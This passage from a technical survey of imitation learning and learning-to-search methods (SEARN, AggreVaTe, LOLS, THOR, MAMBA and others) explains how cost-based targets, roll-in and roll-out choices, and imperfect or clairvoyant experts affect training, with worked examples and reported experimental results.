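| SATRA | 3 | Y |

To find the best letters to follow "SA", one compares "SA" with every beginning of "SUNDAY". The closest are "S" and "SU", each one edit away. Completing "SA" with the letters that come after "S" or "SU" in "SUNDAY" gives "SAUNDAY" or "SANDAY", both one edit from the correct word, so the best next letters are U and N. A single table of edit distances gives the best next letters for every step of a transcript, and computing it usually takes negligible time compared with the neural network's calculations.

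Any letter outside the best set adds exactly one edit. All disagreements with this expert therefore have the same excess cost, so weighting them by cost would add nothing. The learner needs the correct set of best letters for each state.

*Optimal completion distillation* trains the model only on text it has generated and gives the best next letters equal probability as targets. Sabour and colleagues compared these targets with others on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*.

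| Text the model continues in training | Target for the next letter | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | The correct letter (maximum likelihood) | 10.6% |
| The model's own | The letter at the same position in the correct transcript | 35.6% |
| The model's own | One of the best letters | 10.2% or 12.7%, depending on how ties are broken |
| The model's own | All of the best letters | 9.3% |

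The second row is the closest to a naive version of DAgger. If the model has written "SAU", the label is D, the letter at the next position in "Sunday". Following this rule to the end gives "SAUDAY", which is two edits away from the target. The best next letter is N, which leads to "SAUNDAY", only one edit away. Training on the learner's own states helps only if the labels are right for those states, and here wrong labels more than tripled the error rate.

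The last two rows use the same expert and the same kind of roll-in, so the difference between them shows the value of accepting all equally good actions. On LibriSpeech, a larger speech dataset, replacing maximum likelihood with optimal completion distillation lowered the word error rate from 5.7% to 4.5% on clear recordings and from 15.4% to 13.3% on harder ones.

Equal probabilities are not always the best target when many actions are correct. *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (Welleck, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) trains a model that can start a sentence with any of its words and then fill in the text on either side, so every word of the correct sentence is a correct first action. An expert that favours none of the many possible orders is hard for a model to imitate. The training therefore begins with equal probabilities and gradually shifts the targets towards the correct words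 to which the model itself gives higher probability.

### SEARN and its shortcut

SEARN, the method of Daumé and colleagues, was designed to work with any final cost, including one that does not split into separate steps. It trains a series of classifiers and mixes them:

1. Start with a policy h that always follows the expert.
2. Use h to build a complete output for every training input.
3. At each step along the way, try every possible action and let h finish the output.
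4. Record each action's final cost minus the lowest final cost among the actions.
5. Train a cost-sensitive classifier h′ on all these examples.
6. Replace h with a mixture that uses h′ with probability β at each step and the old h otherwise.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the expert's share is very small, then remove the expert and rescale the other shares.

The mixture is like SMILe's, but SMILe's classifiers learn only from the expert's actions. SEARN also differs from AggreVaTe because the current mixture, not the expert, finishes each trial. The mixture may choose at random, so the final cost of an action varies between roll-outs. Averaging many roll-outs reduces this noise but takes a lot of computation. An eight-letter word has 26 possible letters at each step, so even one roll-out per action requires 208 roll-outs in every round.

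In their sequence-labelling experiments, Daumé and colleagues replaced the mixture's cost-to-go with the expert's, which needs no roll-out under Hamming loss. They report that this shortcut works about as well as the alternatives on easy problems, where a low loss is achievable. It usually did better than a single roll-out per action, probably because one roll-out is so noisy.

The shortcut had no theoretical support at first, because SEARN's guarantee assumes that the current policy does the roll-out. Ross and Bagnell later showed that SEARN with the shortcut is a special case of AggreVaTe, in which the policy class consists of all mixtures of classifiers and the online learning algorithm Frank-Wolfe adds each new classifier. AggreVaTe's analysis therefore applies to a procedure that people were already using.

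SEARN's guarantee requires setting β to 1/T³ and running 2T³ ln T rounds, which is impractical: an eight-letter word would need about 2,100 rounds. Daumé and colleagues instead chose β and the number of rounds by testing on separate data. In their labelling experiments, SEARN was more accurate than classifying each item separately with the same type of classifier. But they did not run the same search with plain labels in place of costs, so it is unknown how much the costs contributed.

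They also mention a weakness of the expert itself, which treats the recorded answer as certain even when the data are noisy. SEARN can miss a cautious output that would have a small loss whatever the truth is, if reaching that output takes more than one step away from the recorded answer.

### How much the costs helped

Several studies compare cost-based training with imitation of the correct answer. They date from 2015 to 2017 and used small models, so the sizes of their gains are mainly of historical interest.

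Sun and colleagues tested AggreVaTeD on parsing handwritten algebra, where the task is to find the structure of equations from images of their symbols. The parser's input was limited to the most recent symbols in its stack, its buffer of unread symbols and its list of links. Its score was the share of symbols assigned the right head.

| Training | Recurrent network | Network without memory |
|---|---|---|
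| Copying the expert on the expert's own states | 0.813 | 0.325 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0.256 | 0.227 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 0.826 | 0.386 |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.924 | 0.851 |

The figures are for the ordinary gradient; the natural gradient gave AggreVaTeD slightly lower scores, 0.915 and 0.800. Sun and colleagues quote an earlier DAgger result of 0.832, but that parser used a different kind of model, a support vector machine, and the margin on AggreVaTeD's scores is ±0.10. AggreVaTeD's lead over DAgger is therefore weak evidence for training on costs. Its gain over copying is larger, especially without memory, but AggreVaTeD differs from copying in both the training states and the training signal. Running DAgger with the same networks would have separated the two effects.

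Chang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the training signal. Their parser and its main rival both used a dynamic oracle and the same four-part design of stack, buffer, links and actions, but only theirs learned from the size of each cost. Averaged over ten languages, it gave 86.8% of words the right head, against 85.4% for the rival. However, it also used a small neural network, while the rival used a simpler linear model. On English, replacing a basic learner with the neural network and a better optimiser raised their parser's score from 89.3% to 92.3%, so the choice of learner could account for the whole difference.

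SEARNN applies SEARN's idea to recurrent networks. At each step, it tries possible next tokens, completes the output after each one, and measures the cost of the result. As the training target, Leblond and colleagues use either the lowest-cost token or probabilities proportional to e^(−αc), where c is a token's cost. With α = 10, two tokens with costs of 0 and 0.1 get target probabilities of about 73% and 27%, and a token with a cost of 1 gets almost none.

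| Task and measure | Maximum likelihood | SEARNN |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, wrong letters | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Spelling correction, edit distance, 30% of letters corrupted | 19.3% | 17.7% |
| Spelling correction, edit distance, 50% of letters corrupted | 41.9% | 37.1% |
| German–English translation, BLEU (higher is better) | 24.8 | 26.8 |
| The same translation task with dropout | 27.4 | 28.2 |

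The first three rows give the result for the better of the two kinds of target. Under Hamming loss, the expert's costs contain no information beyond the labels, so the handwriting result must have another source, such as training on the network's own states or the softer targets. In the translation experiments, the expert did the roll-in, so the network learned to continue correct text, as in maximum likelihood training. The gain of 2 BLEU points therefore comes from the new targets. It shrank to 0.8 with *dropout*, a standard technique that reduces overfitting by randomly disabling parts of the network during training, so some of the original gain may have come from less overfitting rather than from the costs.

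SEARNN's roll-outs also take a lot of computation. The English vocabulary in the translation task had 22,822 words, so trying every word at every step of a 20-word sentence would take more than 450,000 roll-outs. Leblond and colleagues tried 25 words per step, which takes 500. On the smaller tasks, five tokens per step kept essentially all of the improvement and made training about five times faster. One way to choose the tokens was to take those the network scored highest, a simplified form of a technique that Goodman, Vlachos and Naradowsky introduced in 2016 for semantic parsing, which turns sentences into representations of their meaning.

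### When the best completion is hard to find

To give exact costs, the expert must know the best way to finish any partial output, and in translation this usually takes too much computation to work out. *BLEU* counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, and one word can affect several of these sequences. It is also a score for a whole test set, so Leblond and colleagues had to use a version modified for single sentences as their cost.

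A common substitute for the best completion is to copy the rest of the reference, but this can go badly wrong when the learner has changed the word order. If the reference is "the meeting was cancelled yesterday" and the learner has written "yesterday the", copying from the third word onwards gives "yesterday the was cancelled yesterday", even though the learner could still have written "yesterday the meeting was cancelled". The estimated cost of starting with "yesterday" is therefore far too high. Leblond and colleagues used a custom expert for translation, but training on the network's own partial translations still worked poorly. They suggest that the expert may not have been good enough to give a useful signal after a bad start.

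Welleck and colleagues also got their best results when the expert did the roll-in. They think the noise from the learner's early states outweighs their benefit, especially when the network is large enough to fit the training data almost perfectly. Optimal completion distillation, by contrast, trained on the model's own text from the start and beat maximum likelihood. Its expert is exact after any mistake, which may explain the difference, although the tasks and models also differ.

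Summarisation is harder still. Daumé and colleagues trained a program that builds a summary from words in the source documents, adding a word only after adding the word's head. The score was ROUGE, which counts the pairs of neighbouring words that the summary shares with human-written summaries. Finding the best completion under this rule is intractable, so they estimated it with *beam search*, which extends several partial summaries in parallel and keeps only the best 20 at each step. At 100 words, the trained program scored 0.0415, compared with 0.0345 for a version that could only select whole sentences and 0.0729 for the beam search, which had access to the human summaries. An approximate expert was therefore good enough to train a useful program. But the expert's estimated costs can rank two actions in the wrong order if the search finds a good completion for the worse action and misses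 a better one for the other.

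## Who should finish the rollout when the expert is flawed or cannot be matched

AggreVaTe scores each action by what happens when the expert finishes the run, but once deployed, the learner has to finish it. The score is too optimistic if the learner cannot do what the expert would do next, and it can be too pessimistic if the expert is poor and the learner could do better.

### The narrow road

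Ross and Bagnell themselves point out that the learner may be unable to match the expert. In their example, a driver can reach a goal by a short, narrow road with a cliff on either side or by a longer, safer one. The expert takes the short road. No policy in the learner's class can stay on that road, but some can drive the longer one safely.

Suppose the expert's cost is 5 on the short road and 8 on the long one. The learner can drive the long road as well as the expert, but on the short road it crashes half the time, and a trip with a crash has a cost of 100.

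| Road | Cost if the expert finishes | Cost if the learner finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 52.5 |
| Long | 8 | 8 |

AggreVaTe's trials at the junction record the first column, so the learner turns onto the short road and pays 52.5 instead of 8.

The performance difference lemma still holds. A learner that takes the short road has an excess cost of 0 at the junction and 47.5 on the road. One that takes the long road has an excess cost of 3 at the junction and none afterwards, so its total is lower. Training goes wrong because it treats the collected states as fixed. Once D contains states from the short road, every policy in the class has a large loss on them, even those that would never go there. Turning onto the long road does not reduce that loss, and it adds 3 at the junction. AggreVaTe's guarantee still holds, but only because ε_class is now large. Validation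 on task cost would help if some round had produced a policy that takes the long road, but nothing in training leads the learner to one.

### The LOLS procedure

If the learner finished every roll-out, the trials would record the second column. But a beginner may crash on both roads, and its roll-outs would then reveal little about either. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, proposed a compromise called LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), in which the expert finishes some roll-outs and the learner finishes the rest. They describe it for structured prediction:

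1. Take a training input and build an expert from its correct output.
2. For each step t of the output, let the current learner make all the decisions before t.
3. In the state it reaches, try every possible action.
4. After each trial action, let the expert finish with probability β and the current learner otherwise.
5. Record each action's final cost minus the lowest final cost among the actions.
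6. Update the learner on the T examples from this input, then go on to the next input.

The same policy runs a roll-out from start to finish, whereas SEARN redraws the policy at every step. The theory covers a policy picked at random from all the rounds, but in practice keeping the latest one is enough.

With β = 0.5, the short road has an average cost of 28.75 at the junction and the long road has a cost of 8, so the learner takes the long road. The short road would have the lower average cost only if the expert finished more than about 94% of the roll-outs.

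### The other combinations

Chang and colleagues also worked out what goes wrong with the other choices of roll-in and roll-out.

| Roll-in | Expert finishes | Either finishes, at random | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | High task cost despite low training loss | The same | The same |
| Learner | Can miss a large, easy improvement | LOLS | Plain reinforcement learning |

The car by the ditch illustrates the top left cell. If the expert does the roll-in, every trial takes place at the centre of the road. Steering right there has a cost-to-go of 0, because the expert steers back. Training therefore doesn't discourage the turn and never produces an example at the edge. A learner that steers right and then goes straight has a training loss of 0 but ends up in the ditch. The paper's counterexample has the same structure, with two decisions.

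If the learner finishes some of the roll-outs, the trials show that steering right can lead to the ditch, but this doesn't help a learner that cannot avoid the turn. In the second counterexample, the two possible first actions look identical to the learner, so it has to choose at random. Half of its runs reach a state that the expert never visits, and training still contains no example of what to do there.

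In the third counterexample, the learner does its own roll-in and the expert always finishes the run. Here is a numerical version with two actions per run.

| First action | Final cost if c comes second | Final cost if d comes second |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| b | 1.01 | 0 |

The expert always plays c second. The states after a and b look the same to the learner, so it has to use the same second action in both. When the expert finishes the rollout, a costs 1.00 and b costs 1.01, so the learner plays a. In the state after a, d is slightly better than c, so the learner settles on a followed by d. This costs 0.99, although switching only its first action to b would reduce the cost to 0. If the expert and a learner that already plays d second each finish half the rollouts (β = 0.5), a costs 0.995 on average and b costs 0.505, so the learner switches to b.

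The delivery program that missed a two-turn shortcut had the same problem, because the expert turned back after the first turn. Mixed roll-outs would reveal the shortcut only if the learner already tended to make the second turn.

In the last cell, the learner does everything and the expert has no influence on training, so the learner has to discover good behaviour by trial and error.

### What LOLS guarantees

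Let π̄ be the policy picked at random from all the rounds. Its *one-step gain* at step t is the amount by which its task cost would fall if the best policy in Π chose the action at step t and π̄ made every other decision. Chang and colleagues prove that

β × (J(π̄) − J(π*)) + (1−β) × (the sum of the one-step gains) ≤ Tδ

The first term compares the learner with the expert, and the second compares it with small changes to itself. On the right, δ is the average cost of the learner's choices under mixed roll-outs, minus a target. The target is β times the lowest cost available when the expert finishes the roll-out, plus (1−β) times the lowest cost available when the learner finishes it.

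At the junction with β = 0.5, the target is half of 5 plus half of 8, or 6.5. The learner takes the long road at a cost of 8, so the right-hand side is 1.5. The left-hand side is also 1.5, because the learner's cost is 3 more than the expert's, which counts for half, and no single change would improve the learner. The bound is therefore exact here. No learner could have reached the target, because it would have to take the short road when the expert finishes and the long road when the learner finishes. With mixed roll-outs, δ can therefore stay above zero even if the policy class is unrestricted. With β = 1, LOLS is almost the same as AggreVaTe and this part of the gap disappears.

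The first term can be negative when the expert is very poor. If the expert's task cost is 100 and the learner's is 20, the first term is −40, so the one-step gains could add up to 80 even with δ = 0. The learner may then be far from the best it could do, even though it performs much better than the expert.

A policy with no one-step gains is *locally optimal*, and reaching one can take an extremely long time. The proof uses a task with two actions, 0 and 1, and policies whose choice depends only on the step, so each policy is a string of T digits. The algorithm is given the exact task cost of every policy that differs from its current one in a single digit, which is more information than LOLS gets, and it always moves to the one with the lowest cost. With three steps, it can go from 000 to 001, 011, 111 and 110 before it stops. For longer strings, some costs make it visit a number of policies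 proportional to 2^T, so each additional step roughly doubles the number of policies visited. This is a worst case, and the construction does not apply to Hamming loss, where fixing one label never makes another one wrong.

### The LOLS experiments

Chang and colleagues tested all six combinations on three tasks, with β = 0.5 for the mixture. The most informative task is English dependency parsing, because there they varied the quality of the expert. The optimal expert was a dynamic oracle. The suboptimal expert, which was the default before dynamic oracles, made the right choice when it was obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise. The bad expert took arbitrary legal actions throughout. The score is the percentage of words assigned the right head. The learner did the roll-in in the first three columns of results.

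| Expert | Expert finishes | Mixture (LOLS) | Learner finishes | SEARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 84.0 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 63.4 |

When an arbitrary expert replaced the optimal one, scores fell by 15 points with AggreVaTe-style roll-outs but by only 1 with LOLS. Mixing expert and learner roll-outs, as LOLS does, therefore protects against a bad expert on this task. It scores 13.6 points higher than AggreVaTe-style roll-outs if the expert is bad and only 0.2 lower if the expert is optimal. Roll-in by the expert was worse than roll-in by the learner in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was the optimal expert with roll-outs by the learner, where expert roll-in scored 88.2 and learner roll-in 86.9.

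Using mixed roll-outs to guard against a flawed expert lost more accuracy in part-of-speech tagging, which means labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Expert roll-outs gave 95.61% correct tags and mixed ones 94.13%, which is about a third more errors. The cost is Hamming loss, so the expert's roll-out gives each tag's excess cost exactly. When the learner finishes the rollout, its later mistakes add to the total and probably just make the comparison noisier. SEARN also beat LOLS on this task, with 94.88%.

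The third task was cost-sensitive classification of network connections as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. The program chose among five labels by repeatedly halving the set of candidates.

| Average cost | Expert finishes | Mixture | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert, expert roll-in | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| Optimal expert, learner roll-in | 0.267 | 0.266 | 0.266 |
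| Bad expert, expert roll-in | 1.670 | 1.664 | 0.316 |
| Bad expert, learner roll-in | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.266 |

When the learner did the roll-in, the choice of roll-out policy made no difference, even with a bad expert. A run has at most three decisions, so few remain for the roll-out policy to get wrong. The main evidence for mixed roll-outs is therefore the parsing result, which comes from one language and a small linear model.

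LOLS also has a version for problems without a correct output. For example, the owner of a website may want to improve on a rule-based program that lays out its pages, using only visitors' reactions. Most visitors see a page from the current learner. For a small random share, LOLS changes one decision at random, lets either the rule-based program or the learner complete the layout, and records the reaction to that single page. Chang and colleagues proved a regret bound for this version but did not test it.

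### When the expert can succeed from anywhere

An expert can also be too good to provide useful costs. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Rewarding Progress*, using language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. After each of the learner's steps, a second model, the *prover*, attempts to finish the solution. When they rewarded the learner for leaving a strong prover with a high chance of success, it learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after that, but the learner could not.

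They therefore reward the *change* in the prover's chance of success, which corresponds to the excess cost with its sign reversed. Rephrasing the question then earns no reward. However, a prover that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails gives almost every step the same score.

Suppose a good step raises the learner's chance of success from 10% to 20%, and the prover is the same model with several attempts, succeeding if any attempt is correct. With four attempts, the step raises the prover's chance from 34% to 59%, so its benefit is clearer than in the learner's own results. With 32 attempts, the step raises the prover's chance only from 97% to 99.9%. In the experiments, four attempts also worked better than 2 or 32 when a two-billion-parameter model used the scores to search for solutions.

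A good prover also has to rank steps in roughly the same order as the learner's own results would, but it can be weaker than the learner. Setlur and colleagues trained learners with two and nine billion parameters by reinforcement learning, adding the prover's scores to the usual reward for a correct answer. For both learners, a two-billion-parameter prover worked better than a nine-billion-parameter one. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, adding the scores raised accuracy by more than 7% and needed about a sixth of the training samples to reach the same accuracy.

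### Starting from the expert's states

Ross and Bagnell's own alternative, NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), swaps the expert's and learner's roles in AggreVaTe. In each round, the algorithm picks a random step t, lets the expert act up to that step, takes a trial action, and lets the current learner finish. It then adds the costs to the data set and retrains the learner on all of it. The first round can use the expert's cost-to-go, so no initial policy is needed.

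The costs now reflect the learner's abilities. Trials of the short road have an average cost of 52.5, and a learner that can already drive the long road will choose it. But the expert's runs contain no states from the long road, so NRPI cannot teach the learner to drive it. If the learner starts out crashing on both roads, it may never find out that one of them is safe.

The guarantee reflects this. For any policy π′ in the class,

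J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + Tε_regret + T × Q_max × D

where Q_max is the largest cost-to-go and D measures how far the training states are from those π′ would visit. D is 0 if the two distributions are the same at every step and 2 if they never overlap. Let π′ be the safe long-road policy, with T = 10 and Q_max = 100. The two roads share only the junction, so D is 1.8 and the last term is 1,800, far more than any trip can cost. The bound is demanding even for similar policies. With 100 steps that each cost at most 1, D has to be below 0.0001 to keep the last term below 1.

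NRPI therefore suits an expert whose route the learner can follow, even if the learner cannot match the expert's precision. The training states do not have to come from the expert, so someone who knows that both roads matter can include states from both. Ross and Bagnell note that some earlier reinforcement learning methods handle a mismatch better, because the mismatch multiplies their error by a factor instead of adding a fixed amount to it. They report no experiments with NRPI.

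Recent work on language models uses a similar arrangement. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), the model continues from the opening part of a correct solution that an earlier version of it found after many attempts. This makes success more likely, so the model receives a reward to learn from more often. *POPE* (2026) shows the need for this help. A four-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half the problems in a standard training set, even with 32 attempts at each. Correct solutions helped the model explore the hard problems even when training it to copy them was ineffective.

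### Looking several steps ahead

A different compromise is to let the learner act for k steps and use the expert's cost-to-go only for the rest. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, call this method THOR. The learner minimises

the cost of its next k steps + the expert's estimated cost from the state it then reaches

With k = 1, the objective is AggreVaTe's, and with no limit on k, it is ordinary reinforcement learning. The two-turn shortcut needs k = 2 so that the learner makes both turns before the expert's estimate applies. On the narrow road, k has to be large enough to include the crash.

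The theory assumes an estimate V̂ that differs from the best possible policy's cost by about ε in every state. It uses a *discount factor* γ slightly below 1, so a cost n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as one now. On some tasks, a learner with k = 1 has a cost at least on the order of εγ/(1−γ) higher than the best policy's. With larger k, the extra cost is at most on the order of εγᵏ/(1−γᵏ). For γ = 0.99, the multiplier on ε is 99 for k = 1, about 9.5 for k = 10 and about 1.5 for k = 50.

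The task behind the first result lets the learner choose at every step between a free lane and a lane that costs 1 per step. The estimated future cost is slightly more than 0.5 in the free lane and slightly less than 0.5 in the costly one. A learner that looks one step ahead therefore always moves to the costly lane. A learner that plans two steps ahead stays in the free lane for now, because it would incur a cost of 1 by moving immediately. If it replans after every step, it postpones the move forever.

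These results assume that the policy class contains a policy that minimises the k-step cost in every state. They therefore apply when the expert is flawed or the estimate is poor, but not when the learner's policy class is too limited to contain such a policy.

Sun and colleagues tested THOR on simulated control tasks under harder conditions than in the AggreVaTeD experiments. They fitted the value estimate to a batch of recorded expert runs and discarded the expert, so the estimate was unreliable in states the expert had not visited. On the four tasks with continuous actions, AggreVaTeD learned very little from this estimate, and THOR needed a k of about 20 to 30% of the full horizon to do well. On Acrobot with 200-step runs, THOR with a k of 50 or 100 clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning. THOR can make some use of an expert that exists only as recordings, but k has to be tuned,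 and a larger k makes the learning signal noisier.

### Learning from the best of several experts

Several experts may be available, each good in different situations. Suppose a trip has two halves. Expert A needs 10 minutes for the first and 30 for the second, while expert B needs 30 and 10. Both take 40 minutes in total, so choosing which one to imitate for the whole trip doesn't save any time.

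Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, instead assume that whichever expert is best from the next state will finish. From the halfway point, the best expert is B, who needs 10 more minutes. Starting on A's route therefore takes 10 + 10 = 20 minutes in total, and starting on B's takes 30 + 10 = 40. The learner follows A's route to the halfway point and B's from there, arriving in half the time either expert would take. They prove that choosing actions this way does at least as well as every expert from every state.

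A simpler rule is to follow whichever expert has the lowest expected cost in the current state. This rule is also never worse than any single expert, but both experts have an expected cost of 40 at the start, and if the tie goes to B, the trip takes 40 minutes. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) notes that such policies can get different results depending on how ties are broken. Unlike a one-step look-ahead, the rule also cannot improve on an expert that is best everywhere.

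The resulting algorithm, MAMBA, needs an estimate of each expert's expected cost in every state. In each round, the learner acts up to a random step, then a randomly chosen expert finishes the run, and the resulting data improves the estimate for that expert. The learner then completes a full run of its own and updates its policy. MAMBA averages over look-aheads of different lengths, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls the weight on longer ones. At λ = 0 it looks one step ahead, as AggreVaTeD does, and at λ = 1 it is full reinforcement learning. At λ = 0.9 the average look-ahead is ten steps.

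The guarantee is that the learner's best policy costs at most as much as the best expert for each starting state, minus any gain from the one-step look-ahead, plus errors from the limits of the policy class and from the cost estimates. The estimates are the weak point because nobody knows in advance which expert is best in a given state. Roll-outs alone therefore cannot provide an unbiased cost, and every expert's estimate has to be accurate.

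Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks with partly trained, fairly poor experts. With λ = 0.9, it beat both AggreVaTeD and reinforcement learning on all four, even with a single expert. Adding experts that were strictly worse than the first improved learning further, but the gain was smaller on the more complex robots because the same number of runs was spread over more estimates. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) uses runs more efficiently by choosing which expert to run instead of picking one at random.

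If every expert is poor in some state, both methods still imitate the least bad one. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, therefore add the learner itself to the set. In their method, RPI, the policy that looks best at the switching point finishes the run. RPI rates experts optimistically when it is uncertain about them but rates the learner cautiously, so the experts do most of the roll-outs at first and the learner takes over as it improves. With three experts per task, RPI did best on all eight of the main control tasks, ahead of MAMBA and plain reinforcement learning. On one task, Liu and colleagues report a score of 645 with three experts and less than 600 with any one of them.

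Taking the better of the expert and the learner corrects for a flawed expert, but it does not solve the narrow-road problem. The expert's cost there is 5 and the learner's is 52.5, so the lower of the two is still 5, and a one-step look-ahead still leads to the turn. LOLS avoids this by averaging the two costs. RPI looks further ahead, so it can account for the crash if it comes soon after the junction.

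The learner can replace the expert with a policy it can already carry out. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts a team of agents from a weak policy learned by imitation, then learns which agents should keep that policy's actions and which have surpassed them. On a scale where 1 is the expert's performance, the team reached 1.02 and 1.14 on two of the four tasks, and no other method in the comparison exceeded 1. If the experts remain available after training, the learner does not need to match them. *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns only how often to hand control to each expert in each state, and measures its regret against the best rule of that kind.

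## Experts that know more than the learner can observe

On the narrow road, the learner lacked the expert's skill. A learner can also lack information that the expert has, such as the internal game state that the planner in Super Mario Bros. could read.

Better-informed experts are common in simulation because the simulator already stores the full state, and most tasks are far easier to solve when nothing is hidden. *PTLD* (2026) describes a common recipe in robotics: reinforcement learning trains an expert that can read the exact state of the objects it handles, and then a second policy, which has only the robot's real sensors, learns from that expert. Full information also makes route planning easier. In *Learning Heuristic Search via Imitation* (2017), an expert with the full map runs Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm backwards from the goal, which gives the cost-to-go from every point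 in one pass. A planner without the map would have to consider every map consistent with what it has seen so far.

*Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2017) calls an expert that fully knows the hidden state *clairvoyant*. This expert's action labels and costs-to-go both depend on facts the learner cannot see, which distorts each signal differently.

### Two doors

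A prize is behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and the expert knows which. The learner has ten steps. Opening a door ends the task, at a cost of 0 if the prize is there and 1 if it isn't. Never opening a door also costs 1. Before opening one, the learner can look, which costs 0.1 and shows where the prize is, or wait, which costs 0.05 and shows nothing.

The expert opens the correct door immediately, so half of its labels are "left", half are "right", and none are "look". A learner that copies these labels can only guess, so its expected cost is 0.5.

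AggreVaTe's trials at the first step record these costs:

| Trial action | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Open the right door | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Look | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Waiting appears to have the lowest cost because the expert takes over afterwards and opens the correct door. The averages are the same at every step up to the ninth, so the learner waits nine times. At the tenth step, waiting would cost 1.05 because there is no time left to open a door, so the learner guesses. Its expected cost is 9 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.95, nearly twice the expected cost of copying the labels. Looking and then opening the correct door would have cost 0.1.

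As in the narrow road example, training treats the collected states as fixed, so it penalizes the learner for looking but does not reward it for being better informed at the next step.

### Uncertainty that vanishes after one step

Let h be the learner's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Choudhury and colleagues show that training on a clairvoyant expert's cost-to-go amounts to learning

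Q̃(h,a) = the average of Q*(s,a) over the states s that are possible given h

*QMDP*, a well-known approximation for planning with hidden states, uses this quantity. It assumes that any uncertainty will be gone after the next action. If that were true, waiting one step would be the best choice at the doors.

AggreVaTe's guarantee doesn't rule out this failure. Choudhury and colleagues restate the guarantee relative to a hypothetical expert that follows Q̃, because no learner could match the clairvoyant one. At the doors, that hypothetical expert also waits nine times and guesses. They illustrate the failure with a robot trying to leave a dark room. The expert can see the door and never touches the light switch, so the robot learns to search blindly. They suggest rewarding the expert for reducing uncertainty, but do not test this.

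The assumption is harmless if the information arrives whatever the learner does. If a light came on above the correct door at step 2, waiting really would cost 0.05. The assumption is also harmless if no later decision depends on the hidden fact. The delivery robot made only one decision, at its fork, so averaging the expert's costs gave the right answer. The assumption does little damage when the actions that advance the task also reveal what the learner needs to know.

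### Planning with clairvoyant experts

Choudhury and colleagues chose two planning problems of this last kind. In the first, a program searches for a path across a 200 × 200 grid with hidden obstacles. It repeatedly picks a point to expand, which reveals whether obstacles block the moves from that point, and the cost is the number of points it expands. Any expansion can reveal obstacles, so the program has no separate action for looking. The researchers trained the program with a form of AggreVaTe on 200 maps of each type and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the average cost on a scale where 0 is 200 expansions and 1 is 5,000.

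| Type of map | Clairvoyant cost-to-go, learner's searches included | Supervised learning on the expert's searches | Always expanding the point nearest the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls with shifting gaps | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Mazes | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Several dead-end traps | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The method had the lowest cost on seven of the eight types of map, although its lead was negligible on the maps with several traps. In a simulated canyon, a version for helicopters found a route after 18 expansions, compared with 142 for a greedy search and 2,531 for A*, a standard search algorithm. These results show that a clairvoyant expert can be a good source of costs, but not that costs are better than labels, because the supervised baseline also trained on different states.

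In the second problem, a robot chooses where to go next in an unknown scene and is rewarded for how much of it it sees. When the robot could move freely, Choudhury and colleagues trained it only on how much new surface the next viewpoint would reveal. If each view adds less on average as the robot sees more, always choosing the largest expected gain achieves at least 63% of the best possible result, before accounting for learning errors. When the robot's travel was limited, they trained it on the expert's full reward-to-go instead.

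The simpler signal did better against hand-designed rules. On maps containing two parallel lines, the robot that moved freely saw 42 to 45% of the surface, against 36 to 41% for the best rule (95% confidence intervals). With a travel budget, the robot saw 18 to 27% and the best rule 21 to 26%, so the advantage disappeared. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the next view's value is easier to predict from a partial map than a whole route's value.

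### The imitation gap

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) study imitation when the expert has information hidden from the learner. They prove that a learner with an unrestricted policy class, trained to match the expert's action probabilities, learns the average of the expert's policy over all states that look the same to the learner. They call the difference between this average and the expert's policy the *imitation gap*.

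A learner that averages over the expert's actions can do worse than if it followed a different policy available to it. In the Poisoned Doors task, one door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code. One of the other doors, chosen at random each time, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The expert always opens the door that gives 2, but the learner can't see which one it is. With four doors, a learner that imitates the expert picks at random among the three without a code and gets −0.67 on average, although entering the code would give it 1.

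Weihs and colleagues also varied how much farther the expert could see than the learner. In a grid world, the learner had to find a goal in one of the corners but could see only a few squares around itself. They trained it by behaviour cloning on experts with different ranges of vision, 25 times for each pairing of learner and expert. When both had the same range, the learner found the goal almost as fast as that range allowed. Giving the expert even slightly longer vision made the learner much slower, though the largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst results.

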